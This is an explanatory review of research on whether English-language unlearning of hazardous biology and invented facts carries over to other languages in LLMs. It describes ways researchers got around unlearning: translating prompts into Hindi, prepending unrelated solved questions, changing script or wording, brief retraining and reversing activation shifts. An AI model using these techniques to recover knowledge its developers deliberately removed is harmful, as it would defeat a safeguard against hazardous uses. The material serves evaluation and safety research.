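How Doshi and Stickland chose their models helps explain the low English scores. For all but one of the unlearned models, they adjusted the training until accuracy fell below 20%. A model that had forgotten everything but still answered would score about 25%, so this rule tends to select models that leave questions unanswered. The exception was Zephyr with RMU on WMDP, for which they used the model that Li, Pan and colleagues released. That model also often failed to answer.

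Translation was one of several ways to get around the unlearning. In five of the 12 combinations of model, method and subject, putting solved questions from an unrelated subject first worked best. After LLMU, Llama's accuracy on general biology rose from 11.7% to 39.6% when five solved chemistry questions came first, all in English. Apparently the model had learned to give no answer when a prompt looked like the text it was trained to forget, and translating the prompt into Hindi was one way to make it look different.

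### Had the knowledge gone in English?

If a model has only learned to withhold an answer in English, there is no reason to expect the knowledge to be missing in Hindi. Doshi and Stickland tested whether unlearning had removed the knowledge or only suppressed it by training their unlearned models further on ordinary web pages. After 1,000 steps, both Llama versions scored about 72% to 73% on WMDP biology and 47% on cybersecurity, slightly above the original model.

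Other researchers got similar results with much less text. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) retrained unlearned versions of Zephyr on two examples from the forget set, up to 20 times. For RMU and a method similar to LLMU, this closed an average of 75% of the gap in accuracy between the unlearned models and the original. Two examples can't teach a model most of a subject, so the unlearned models must still have contained the knowledge.

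Li, Pan and colleagues had found more encouraging results. They trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the activations of models unlearned with RMU, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that would elicit the answers had not succeeded after 2,500 steps, but took fewer than 50 on the original model. However, they tried that search on only one question per subject. Knowledge that these tests miss can also be easy to restore with a little training.

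### A method that reasons before it refuses

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, report much better results in Spanish and Russian. Their method, targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU), trains a model to work out whether a question concerns dangerous biology and, if so, to decline politely and offer another topic. DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote the training examples. Training also makes the text to be forgotten less probable, but this part has only a tenth of the weight.

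After unlearning with TRU, Zephyr was tested on the WMDP questions in English and in GPT-4 translations. A DeepSeek model scored the answers from 0 to 10 on relevance, rejection and helpfulness. The average score was 7.01 in English, 6.77 in Spanish and 6.54 in Russian.

The table compares TRU with four other methods on biology. The judged score is the average of the three ratings. The accuracy figures are based on reading the paper's WMDP column as the share of wrong answers, which fits the known figure for RMU.

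| Method | Judged score, English | Judged score, Spanish | Judged score, Russian | WMDP accuracy, English | MMLU accuracy, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRU | 7.01 | 6.77 | 6.54 | 32.7% | 45.8% |
| RMU | 1.93 | Not reported | Not reported | 31.2% | 57.1% |
| Preference optimization (trains the model to say it doesn't know) | 2.26 | Not reported | Not reported | 39.3% | 31.9% |
| Negative preference optimization (uses only the rejected half of DPO) | 0.06 | Not reported | Not reported | 26.6% | 23.2% |
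| Gradient difference (lowers the probability of forget text and raises that of retain text) | 0.00 | Not reported | Not reported | 24.0% | 26.9% |

The judged score measures how well a model declines to answer rather than how much it has forgotten. Gradient difference reduced accuracy to the level of guessing but scored zero because the model produced strings of symbols. English accuracy was almost the same after TRU as after RMU, but their judged scores differ by 5 points.

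The Spanish and Russian results are therefore closer to a test of harmlessness tuning. They fit the finding by Krasnodębska and colleagues that English refusal training works well in Spanish, and both languages have plenty of training data. They don't show whether Zephyr would pick the right answer in Spanish if someone got past the refusal.

The evidence that the other methods fail in Spanish is weaker still, since it consists of a single example for each. Liao and colleagues say that a model trained with negative preference optimization still reveals the same knowledge in Spanish. But when they ask it how one bacterial secretion system differs from others, it responds to the English question with gibberish and to the Spanish one with an unrelated story, in English, about a woman having surgery. In the RMU example, a question about laboratory equipment similarly leads to a passage about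 mental health law in New York.

These replies suggest that the Spanish questions disrupted the models less than the English ones did, but the replies contain none of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. The examples also don't include the original Zephyr's answers, which might have been just as irrelevant.

### The earlier Harry Potter tests

The first tests of unlearning in other languages used fiction. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich trained Llama 2 to forget Harry Potter by replacing names and other details from the books with generic ones. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to translate prompts about the books into Spanish and Russian. They measured "familiarity", GPT-4's rating of how much a model's continuation reflects the Harry Potter world.

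The original and unlearned models both scored much lower on familiarity in these two languages than in English, and the unlearned model still scored below the original. Lynch and colleagues took the difference between the models as a sign of meaningful transfer, but warned that Llama 2's weakness in these languages limited the test.

Sheshadri and colleagues later repeated the Spanish test with clearer results. The original Llama 2 had a familiarity score of 0.683 in Spanish and the unlearned version 0.040, a reduction of 94%. In English, the score fell from 0.533 to 0.044, or 92%. By this measure, the unlearning transferred fully to Spanish.

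A low familiarity score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. When Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions in English about the Harry Potter books, the unlearned model did about as well as the original. It had learned to stop writing in the style of the books, and that habit may be what transferred to Spanish. The result could differ for knowledge of a virus, but a model that had only learned to avoid the subject would offer little protection against someone determined to get an answer.

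### What would a proper test compare?

A proper test would give the same model the same WMDP questions in each language, before and after English unlearning. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published one. Llama's 37.4% in Hindi is hard to interpret without a score from before unlearning. Unlearning removed about two thirds of the model's above-chance accuracy if the original would have scored 60%, but only about a sixth if it would have scored 40%.

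Researchers have made similar comparisons with safer material. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, used invented facts and found that RMU removed essentially all of the targeted knowledge in the language used for unlearning, but an average of 64% when both question and answer were in another language. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) used professionally translated questions about ordinary chemistry as a stand-in for hazardous ones, but unlearned them in English, Spanish and Portuguese together.

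A test on WMDP would also need to distinguish forgetting from other causes of a low score. Counting the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer, as Li, Pan and colleagues did in English, would keep refusals and broken answers from being mistaken for forgetting. Separate figures for answered questions, like those Doshi and Stickland report, would then show how often the model doesn't answer in normal use.

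Testing the model on harmless biology questions in Hindi would show whether it had lost dangerous knowledge or just some of its Hindi. The latter is a risk with LLMU, which lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 51.2% even in English. Specialists who speak the language should also check the translations, because a mistranslated technical term can make a question unanswerable even before unlearning, and a wrong answer afterward would then not be evidence that the model lost knowledge.

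Finally, tests should use larger models. The translated tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which often have little knowledge to remove in languages such as Telugu or Farsi. If a model could answer advanced virology questions equally well in English and Farsi, a failure to remove that knowledge in Farsi would be easier to detect and more dangerous.

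## What do experiments with invented facts show about forgetting across languages?

How well English unlearning carries over to other languages depends on which languages the model learned the fact in. If a model learned an invented fact only in English, English unlearning usually removes most of what had spread to other languages. If it learned the fact separately in several languages, or only in a language other than English, much of it often survives. In one experiment, English unlearning cut a model's recall of invented biographies by 93 points in English, but by only 9 in Chinese and 4 in Russian.

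### Why researchers invent facts

Researchers rarely know which languages a real fact appeared in during pretraining, or how often. They avoid this problem by making up facts, training a model on them in languages they choose, and then trying to remove some of them. They can test the model before and after unlearning, and compare it with a second model trained without the facts they tried to remove, which shows what complete forgetting would look like.

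These experiments usually use TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a 2024 dataset of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs about each. One of them, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, was supposedly born in Kuwait City in 1956 and won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then use between 1% and 10% of them as the forget set and the rest as the retain set. TOFU is in English, so multilingual studies rely on machine translation.

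The main drawback of using invented facts is that the model learns them in a few passes of fine-tuning, not from scattered mentions during pretraining. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* that unlearning may affect knowledge from these two stages differently.

### Two ways to make an answer less likely

Many of these experiments use gradient difference, which trains on the forget and retain sets together but pushes them in opposite directions. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, give its loss as

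loss = −α₁ × (average of −ln p on forget answers) + α₂ × (average of −ln p on retain answers)

where p is the probability of each correct token, and α₁ and α₂ set the weight of each part. Ordinary training lowers −ln p, which makes correct answers more likely. The minus sign in front of α₁ reverses this for the forget set.

Suppose both weights are 1 and every correct token starts with a probability of 0.9. The two parts cancel, so the loss is 0. If the forget tokens fall to 0.1 while the retain tokens stay at 0.9, the loss is −2.2. If the forget tokens fall to 0.001, it is −6.8. The loss has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering the probability of answers the model has already stopped giving, and this can ruin its writing. After gradient difference in French, one model answered a question about Al-Kuwaiti's prize by repeating a garbled version of his name.

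Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely. Its loss is

loss = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + r^β)

where r is the answer's probability divided by its probability under a frozen reference model, and β is a constant. With β set to 1, the loss is 1.39 when r is 1 and 0.19 when r is 0.1, and it can never fall below 0. By the time r reaches 0.1, the push on the answer's log-probability is only 18% as strong as it was at the start. This formula does not include the retain set, so researchers often add a separate term to protect other knowledge.

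As with the DPO loss, neither formula contains anything about other languages, so if the forget set is in English, any forgetting in Russian is a side effect.

### Measuring what is left

Skow and colleagues measure forgetting by "residual access", which compares the unlearned model with its earlier version and with a model that never learned the fact:

residual access = (score after − score if never taught) / (score before − score if never taught)

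The score is the average probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Suppose it is 0.85 before unlearning, 0.45 afterwards and 0.05 for a model that never learned the fact. Residual access is then (0.45 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05), or 50%, which means the model has kept half of what it gained from learning the fact.

The third score can change the conclusion. If the untaught model had scored 0.40, the same drop from 0.85 to 0.45 would have left only 11% of the access. An untaught model can score well above zero because the correct answer often repeats words from the question.

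### Facts learned in several languages

When a model has learned a fact in several languages, unlearning it in one tends to leave it in many of the others. Farashah's team trained the 8-billion-parameter model Aya Expanse on facts about TOFU's invented authors in ten languages, including English. They then had it unlearn two of the authors in each language separately, using three methods: gradient difference, gradient difference with an extra penalty for drifting from the original model, and NPO.

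The model forgot the invented facts mostly in the language used for unlearning, and the pattern was similar for all three methods. For example, after unlearning in English with gradient difference, the model credited Al-Kuwaiti with a made-up "Pearl of the Persia" award in English but still named the Prix Goncourt in French.

There were large exceptions. Unlearning in English reduced the probability of the correct answers in Russian to 38% of its earlier value, and unlearning in Russian reduced it to 20% in English. Unlearning in Farsi reduced it to 31% in Arabic, but unlearning in Arabic had little effect in Farsi. These ratios don't subtract the score of a model that was never taught the facts, so the forgetting may be more complete than they suggest.

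Xiang and colleagues mainly used DPO to make models unlearn the facts, with a reply such as "I'm not sure" as the preferred response and the correct answer as the rejected one. A separate model scored the answers out of 100 for whether they meant the same as the correct ones. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had learned the facts in English, Chinese and Russian, unlearning them in English lowered its score from 97 to 4 in English, from 97 to 88 in Chinese and from 87 to 83 in Russian.

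Unlearning had more effect in other languages. The table shows results for the same model after it had learned the facts in five languages. The first row gives the scores before unlearning, and the other rows give the change in points.

| Unlearned in | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 92 |
| English | −88 | −8 | −45 | −19 | −49 |
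| Chinese | −11 | −90 | −13 | −18 | −13 |
| German | −39 | −8 | −84 | −21 | −28 |
| Russian | −13 | −7 | −13 | −85 | −11 |
| Turkish | −32 | −5 | −30 | −11 | −87 |
| English, German and Turkish | −94 | −58 | −94 | −63 | −89 |

Unlearning in English lowered the score by about half in German and Turkish, a fifth in Russian and a twelfth in Chinese. Combining languages helped more than the separate results suggest. Unlearning in English, German and Turkish together lowered the Chinese score by 58 points, although none of the three had lowered it by more than 8 alone. The 58-point drop varied with the choice of authors, with a margin of about 20 points either way.

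How much forgetting carries over to other languages also depends on the model. In a single run with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, unlearning in English removed 76 of 82 points in Turkish and 70 of 97 in German, but only 11 of 90 in Chinese.

Skow and colleagues also found that unlearning in English helped but wasn't enough. They taught the facts to small Aya, Qwen and Llama models, each in one of three sets of six languages, for nine models in total. They then unlearned the facts with SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't need a reference model. English was the best single language for unlearning in eight of the nine models, but it still left 64% to 77% of the access to the facts in the other five languages.

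Unlearning in all six languages worked better than unlearning in English alone, but it made the models write more gibberish. After English-only unlearning, 55% of answers to questions about the forget set fully revealed the fact. After unlearning in all six languages, only 14% did, but the share of gibberish rose from 3% to 17%. Skow and colleagues also argue that using every language does more damage to the facts a model should keep, but on average the damage was almost the same as with English alone (0.129 and 0.130). The best set of three languages did less damage (0.105) and left 20% of answers revealing the fact.

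The three languages that work best for unlearning on their own are not the best three to use together. In one set of runs, Aya and Qwen models had learned the facts in English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. Unlearning in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish worked best, leaving 29% of the access to the facts in the Aya model and 26% in the Qwen model. Unlearning in English, Spanish and Chinese worked worst, leaving 51% and 55%. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which covers only the three languages not used for unlearning. The test is therefore easier when the unlearning set includes the languages that are hardest to affect by unlearning in other languages.

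Forgetting also transfers only partially between languages when the facts are real. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, taught Llama 3.1 facts in ten languages about real events that happened after its release, such as Hurricane Helene. They tested six unlearning methods and found that forgetting was incomplete when the goal was to remove a fact from every language, and spread to other languages when the goal was to remove it from only one. A model could also lose similar facts that it was meant to retain, such as those about Hurricane Milton, while keeping its general abilities.

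Farashah's team got a different result with stereotypes. They trained Aya Expanse in English to give neutral answers such as "Unknown" to questions that invite a stereotype, like one about a wealthy person's nationality. After this training, the model chose the stereotype much less often in every language they tested. The task is closer to harmlessness tuning than to removing a fact, because the model can succeed by learning one response to a whole type of question. The stereotypes also came from the model's earlier training, so the comparison with invented authors is not exact.

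### Facts learned in one language

A model that learns a fact in only one language can often understand questions about it in other languages, but has trouble answering in them. Skow and colleagues showed this by training three small models on the TOFU facts, each in one of 27 languages at a time. On average, the probability of the correct answer rose by 0.82 in the training language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both the question and the answer were.

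The researchers then made the model unlearn the facts in the language it had learned them in, stopping once at least 95% of the gain in that language was gone. This makes the methods easier to compare, because they all cause a similar amount of forgetting in that language. The researchers tested the results in 174 combinations of language and script. The table shows the share of access removed, averaged over the models. English was only one of the 27 training languages, so these are not English-only results.

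| Method | Question and answer in the training language | Only the question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 30% | 49% |
| Gradient difference | 100% | 96% | 111% | 71% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 18% | 75% |

The 111% average for gradient difference means that correct answers became less likely, on average, than in a model that had never learned the facts, which suggests damage as well as forgetting. Yet in 29% of languages, the method removed less than 90% of the access to the facts.

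RMU, the method that scrambles activations on hazardous text, left more information accessible than the other methods did. Its weak spots included languages with plenty of data. The information remained most accessible in Russian in 27 of 70 models, and in English in 10.

With SimNPO and RMU, changing the language of the question made little difference, less than changing the language of the answer. The training may have mainly suppressed particular wordings of the answer, leaving other wordings of the same fact easier to produce.

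A model can still recall an unlearned fact when the question is written in a different script, even if the language is the same. In another experiment, Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet, while the answers stayed in Hindi's usual script. One question asked which genre an invented author, Kalkidan Abera, mainly writes in. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in the Latin alphabet, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in the usual script. Unlearning with questions in the usual script likewise worked poorly on questions in the Latin alphabet. The pattern held on average across 16 runs with two families of models.

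After unlearning, rewording a question in English can also change the probability of an answer. The probability of one author's name was 0.827 when the question began "Tell me" and 0.621 when it began "What is". As with the hazardous biology questions, translation may be only one of several changes that get around unlearning.

Xiang and colleagues test English unlearning more directly. After learning the facts only in English, Gemma 2 scored 86 in German, 47 in Russian, 31 in Turkish and 12 in Chinese. English unlearning lowered those scores by 73, 40, 29 and 4 points. In this single run, that was about 85% or more of the score in every language except Chinese.

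Qwen2.5's results are harder to interpret because it scored only 10 to 15 outside English even before unlearning. But it knew more than those scores reflected. When the researchers asked questions in German and told the model to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points. A test that accepts only German answers can therefore miss much of what such a model knows, both before and after unlearning.

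### False information that began in another language

Unlearning in English is riskier when a model learned the unwanted material in another language. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, collected 100 news summaries and added a false detail to each. In one, about an exhibition of AI art in New York, they claimed that some works contained hidden messages to manipulate visitors. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 10,000 true articles in English and 2,000 false ones in one of nine languages.

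They then unlearned the false details with gradient difference. When the false articles were in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. The table shows the change in false answers when the articles were in another language. The last two columns leave out the language of the false articles.

| Language of the unlearning text | Asked in English | Asked in the language of the false articles | Asked in high-resource languages | Asked in low-resource languages |
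|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55%, then no further progress | −63% | Smaller drop, sometimes a rise |
| Language of the false articles | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| 20 other languages | +30% | Not reported separately | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half the language of the false articles | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed |

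If the false articles had been in Armenian, for example, someone asking in Armenian could still get many of the false answers. A developer who tested only in English would see a 90% reduction and might think the problem was solved.

Adding more languages was not enough. Using the 20 other languages, which ranged from Spanish to Dyula, a West African language, made false answers more common in languages outside that group. The percentages are relative, so the 117% rise could represent few extra answers if false answers were rare to begin with. Lu and Koehn suggest that unlearning pushes false information into other languages instead of removing it, but they did not check this by examining the model's internal activations.

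Unlearning in a mix of English and the original language also did the least harm. On translated mathematics and science questions, accuracy in English was 92% both before and after mixed unlearning, but fell to 85% after unlearning only in English and to 67% after unlearning only in the original language.

A developer would first have to identify the original language. Lu and Koehn propose comparing the model's perplexity on the false text in different languages; lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. A model trained on false articles in Armenian had a perplexity of 1.09 on those articles, compared with 3.43 for the ordinary Llama 3 Instruct model.

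English unlearning also gave mixed results on facts about invented authors when the model had learned them in another language. In experiments by Xiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 learned the facts in one language only. English unlearning then lowered its score in that language from 99 to 44 for Turkish and from 90 to 49 for German, but only from 95 to 85 for Russian, and it had no effect for Chinese. The Turkish result is surprising because the model could barely answer the English questions used for unlearning, having scored only 11 on these facts in English.

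### When a model only seems to forget

A model can fail every recall test because it answers in the wrong language. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, invented 40 people with details such as a birthday, job and hobby. They taught these details to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean until it had memorized them almost perfectly. They then used English data to make the model unlearn some of the people.

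Answers were scored by how closely they matched the text of the correct answer in the language of the question. Qwen2 answered almost every question in Chinese, so in English, German, Korean and Russian it scored 0 on the people it was supposed to forget and between 0 and 0.03 on the people it was supposed to remember. A correct Chinese answer to an English question shares no words with the correct English answer, so it was counted as forgotten.

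Hwang and colleagues had ChatGPT judge whether Qwen2's answers contained the right information in any language. Qwen2 was right about half of the details it was meant to forget and 92% of those it was meant to keep.

That "half" should be corrected for guessing. The profiles use only two genders, three religions and three levels of education, so random guesses from the lists of possible values would be right about 20% of the time. If a model that was never taught the profiles scored 0.20 and Qwen2 scored nearly 1 before unlearning, a score of 0.50 would mean that Qwen2 could still recall about 38% of the facts. The sample also seems very small, since the scores on the forget set are all close to multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests only 14 questions per language.

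Llama 3.1 switched languages too, but mainly when the question was in English, and it usually answered those questions in Spanish. Llama 2, which learned mostly from English text, rarely switched.

Hwang and colleagues think a multilingual model can satisfy the training by giving the same answer in another language, since unlearning penalizes only the English words. One piece of evidence is that each model switched to the language it represented most like English, which was Chinese for Qwen2 and Spanish for Llama 3.1. The switching almost disappeared when the unlearning data covered all five languages.

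After English refusal training, by contrast, Llama 3.1 often switched to English. That training favors English refusals over harmful English answers. This kind of unlearning instead lowers the probability of particular English answers, which makes responses in other languages relatively more likely.

Text-matching scores are unreliable even without language switching, because a model can word a correct answer differently from the reference answer. Xiang and colleagues found that one common text-matching score agreed with human judgments on only 62% to 68% of answers in three languages, while a GPT-5 judge agreed on 94% to 96%.

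Measuring the probability of the correct answer, as in the studies with ten and 174 languages, avoids only some of these problems. If a model has shifted towards answering in Chinese, the English answer becomes less probable even though the model retains the fact. Skow and colleagues therefore also used a language model to check some of the written answers for disclosures in any language.

### Which languages does forgetting reach?

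Researchers disagree about what makes forgetting spread from one language to another. Lu and Koehn emphasize the amount of data available, because English unlearning worked better in high-resource languages. Farashah and colleagues dispute that this is the main factor. In their experiments, similarity in syntax was the best predictor, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40, ahead of similarity in sounds. But syntactic similarity explained only about 12% to 16% of the differences between language pairs, and Farashah and colleagues did not test script as a predictor.

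Xiang and colleagues argue that script and language family both matter, and that high-resource languages work better as the language of unlearning. Script explains their results better than family does. Unlearning in English affected German and Turkish about equally, although both share a script with English and only German belongs to the same family. Russian, which is in the same family as English but uses another script, changed much less. However, five languages are too few to separate these explanations, and Chinese hardly changed despite having plenty of data.

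Other results also suggest that script matters. Lu and Koehn found that unlearning in Dutch reduced false answers in German by 27, while unlearning in Hindi reduced them in Urdu by only 3. Hindi and Urdu have almost the same grammar but different scripts. The experiment with Hindi in two scripts is stronger evidence, because the language and the words of the question stayed the same.

Names may explain part of this. A name such as Al-Kuwaiti looks much the same in English, German and Turkish but has to be respelled in Russian or Chinese. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" whenever it saw the name would seem to forget in every language with the Latin alphabet. No study here tests this directly. Hwang and colleagues kept all names in English spelling and found that English unlearning still had only a limited effect in other languages, but their models had not forgotten much in English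 either.

The studies conflict most clearly on how much unlearning in Russian affects English. It reduced the probability of the correct English answers by 80% in Aya Expanse, but lowered the English score by only 13 of 95 points in Qwen2.5 and 9 of 92 in Gemma 2. The studies used different models, methods and scores, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference.

Measuring how a particular model represents each language may be more useful than relying on general facts about the languages. Skow and colleagues compared how similar a model's representation of a sentence is to those of its translation and the closest unrelated sentence. This comparison resembles the retrieval test that predicted detoxification in mGPT. They used the comparison to choose three languages for unlearning before running any unlearning on the new facts.

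In six tests with new sets of facts, unlearning in the chosen languages left 8% to 27% less residual access than the average for sets of three languages. In the best case, the model still kept 29% of what it had learned in the languages not used for unlearning, down from 39%.

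## Why might toxic behaviour change across languages when knowledge does not?

Detoxification probably carries over to other languages more easily than unlearning because it changes a broad tendency that a model shows in every language, while unlearning targets particular answers that the model can reach separately in each language. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment on stereotypes rather than toxic text. No published study appears to have tested both methods on the same model in the same languages.

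Three other explanations are possible. Detoxification only has to suppress bad output, whereas unlearning has to remove the knowledge behind it. The two kinds of training may also change different layers of a model, and languages share some layers more than others. Finally, the tests for unlearning may be harder to pass.

### Which layers do languages share?

Researchers often describe a multilingual model as working in three stages. The early layers process the words and script of one language, the middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages largely share, and the late layers turn that meaning back into the words of one language. Researchers call the middle layers language-agnostic because sentences with the same meaning have similar representations there, whatever their language.

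Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this idea on small 12-layer models trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text. English made up 20% to 90% of the text, depending on the model. The team then trained cross-layer transcoders, separate networks that imitate a model's feed-forward layers using features that are easier to interpret. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one, so researchers can trace how information moves through the model.

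For each feature, they counted the pieces of text in each language that activated it and calculated a multilingual score:

score = −(Σ p ln p) / ln 5

where p is each language's share of the total. A feature that responds equally often to all five languages scores 1, and one that responds only to Arabic scores 0. One that divides its activity evenly between French and German scores 0.43.

The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The same pattern appeared with every mix of training languages, including one with no English, and in Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. It was missing from models with only four layers, so it may appear only in models above a certain depth.

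The late layers also contained a few features that were active on at least half of all tokens in one language. When Harrasse and colleagues switched off one language's features and added another's, words in the second language became much more likely, but getting exactly the right word usually took further adjustments.

This picture suggests that whether training transfers may depend on which layers it changes. A change to what the middle layers represent should affect every language, while a change to how the late layers produce English words should affect mainly English.

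### What happens when unlearning changes only one layer?

Taoran Li, Varun Chandrasekaran and Zhiyuan Yu tested this idea in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*. They used high-school chemistry as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and history and law as knowledge to keep. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on exam questions in seven languages, so that it knew the answers in all of them. Then they applied RMU, the method that scrambles a model's activations on unwanted material, using only English, Spanish and Portuguese. Each run changed one of the model's 32 layers.

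The table shows accuracy on the same questions afterwards. German and Hindi were not among the languages used for unlearning.

| Layer changed | Chemistry, English | Chemistry, German | Chemistry, Hindi | History and law, English | History and law, German | History and law, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 68% | 64% | 84% | 58% | 23% |
| 2 | 2% | 0% | 1% | 63% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 | 2% | 0% | 2% | 75% | 35% | 6% |
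| 9 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 77% | 49% | 20% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 79% | 56% | 24% |
| 30 | 86% | 69% | 65% | 84% | 58% | 23% |

Changing layer 2 eliminated correct chemistry answers but also destroyed the model's knowledge of history and law in German and Hindi. Changing layer 30 had almost no effect. At layers 9 and 16, chemistry accuracy fell to 2% or less in all seven languages, and the model kept most of its other knowledge. Unlearning in German, French and Italian at layer 9 worked about as well, so the result does not depend on including English.

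But Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu's only run of unlearning in English alone changed all the layers, not just a middle one. It used gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted answers less likely. Chemistry accuracy fell from 86% to 28% in English, but only by an average of 24 points in the other six languages, where it remained between 43% and 55%. It is therefore unclear whether choosing a better layer would be enough to make English-only unlearning work.

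### How do they choose the layer?

The method, MUTE (Multilingual Unlearning via Targeted Erasure), chooses a layer using two measurements. The first is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly a layer arranges the same questions in two languages. Suppose two questions about acids are close together in German and a question about gases is far from both. If the Hindi versions form the same pattern, CKA is high.

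The second measurement shows whether a layer groups sentences by language:

language specificity = average similarity of unrelated sentences in the same language − average similarity of unrelated sentences in different languages

If these averages were 0.80 and 0.50, the result would be 0.30, and the layer would be grouping sentences largely by language. With averages of 0.61 and 0.60, the result would be 0.01, and language would have little effect on the grouping.

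A layer counts as language-agnostic if its CKA is at least the model's average and its language specificity is no more than a chosen multiple of the model's lowest value. In Llama 3.1, layers 8 to 23 qualified with a multiple of 2.5. For RMU, MUTE then chose layer 9, the earliest of these layers with CKA close to its peak, so that no later layer could rebuild the scrambled information.

The procedure requires some judgement, because Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu set the multiple separately for each model after looking at its curves. CKA also compares patterns but ignores the directions in which the vectors point, so German and Hindi could have a high CKA even if a change that scrambled one would not affect the other. The second measurement only partly makes up for this.

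Unlearning at layers outside the chosen range sometimes worked as well or better. In Qwen2.5, MUTE selected layer 19, where unlearning lowered average chemistry accuracy from 43% to 16%. Unlearning at layer 12, which the rule excludes, lowered it to 2%. History and law accuracy was similar in both cases, at 13% for layer 19 and 12% for layer 12. In Llama 3.1, SimNPO at layer 3 lowered chemistry accuracy to below 1% and left history and law at 60%, slightly better than the 59% at layer 9. Early layers are therefore not always a bad place to unlearn, and the damage at layer 2 may have more to do with RMU than with the layer's depth.

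### Had the chemistry gone?

Llama 3.1 may have kept its chemistry knowledge despite the near-zero scores. Even before fine-tuning, it scored only 3% to 12% on these four-option questions, where guessing would give about 25%. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, and the same could be true after unlearning.

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu offer a second kind of evidence, using the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into word probabilities as if they came from the last layer. Unlearning at layer 9 lowered the probability of the correct chemistry answer from 25–29%, depending on the language, to about 1%. They conclude that the knowledge is really gone.

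However, the probability had been 21% to 23% before the model was taught the answers. A model that had forgotten them should return to about that level, not drop to 1%. The results look more like the model's processing of chemistry questions was scrambled, which is what RMU trains for. Briefly retraining the model would have been a better test, since brief retraining restored much of the knowledge in earlier models that had undergone RMU.

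The result at layer 30 is also hard to interpret. If RMU had scrambled the activations there, accuracy should have dropped, because only two layers remained to repair them. Instead the activations hardly changed, even for English. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu report that other training settings did not help. So this kind of unlearning fails at layer 30. Because it fails in English, its training language, the result can't show whether changes in late layers transfer to other languages.

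### Where does ordinary unlearning act?

Xiang and colleagues let DPO change any layer, then compared Qwen2.5's activations on the same questions about invented authors before and after unlearning. The activations stayed similar through the early and middle layers and diverged in the later ones. The alignment between English questions and their translations also changed little until the later layers.

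One study concluded that unlearning mostly suppresses answers and leaves the underlying facts in place. The researchers tested this by estimating the general change that unlearning makes to a model's activations and reversing it. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5 and 90% in Gemma 2, while random changes of the same size recovered much less. Reversing a change estimated from English questions also recovered some facts in other languages.

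These are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength of the correction on the same facts they used for testing. The technique also requires control of the model's internals, which an ordinary chatbot user doesn't have. But the correction did not contain the missing facts, so the models must already have stored many of them.

The evidence that unlearning acts in late layers is weaker. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so small changes in many early layers could become visible only near the end. In a second analysis of Chinese questions, the activations from before and after unlearning had already separated by layer 10.

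Depth can explain the contrast with detoxification only if English detoxification changes the shared layers more than English unlearning does. There are hints that it might. In GPT-2, the shift that lowered toxicity began in earlier layers, and in larger models it was spread across the network. But those measurements were only in English and used different methods from Xiang and colleagues. Both lines of research used DPO, so the choice of algorithm can't explain any difference in depth.

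### Can a model reach a fact by separate routes?

A model's knowledge of a fact seems to depend partly on something that languages share and partly on something specific to each one. Lizzo and Heck (2026) found this in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, using their own method, UNLEARN. It looks for a small set of directions in the model's weights tied to the unwanted facts, separates them from directions needed for other tasks, and removes them.

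They applied it to translated facts about invented authors and compared the directions it found for each language. Removing the part these directions shared made the model forget the facts in all the languages, while removing the part specific to one language made it forget them only in that language and modestly reduced its general ability there.

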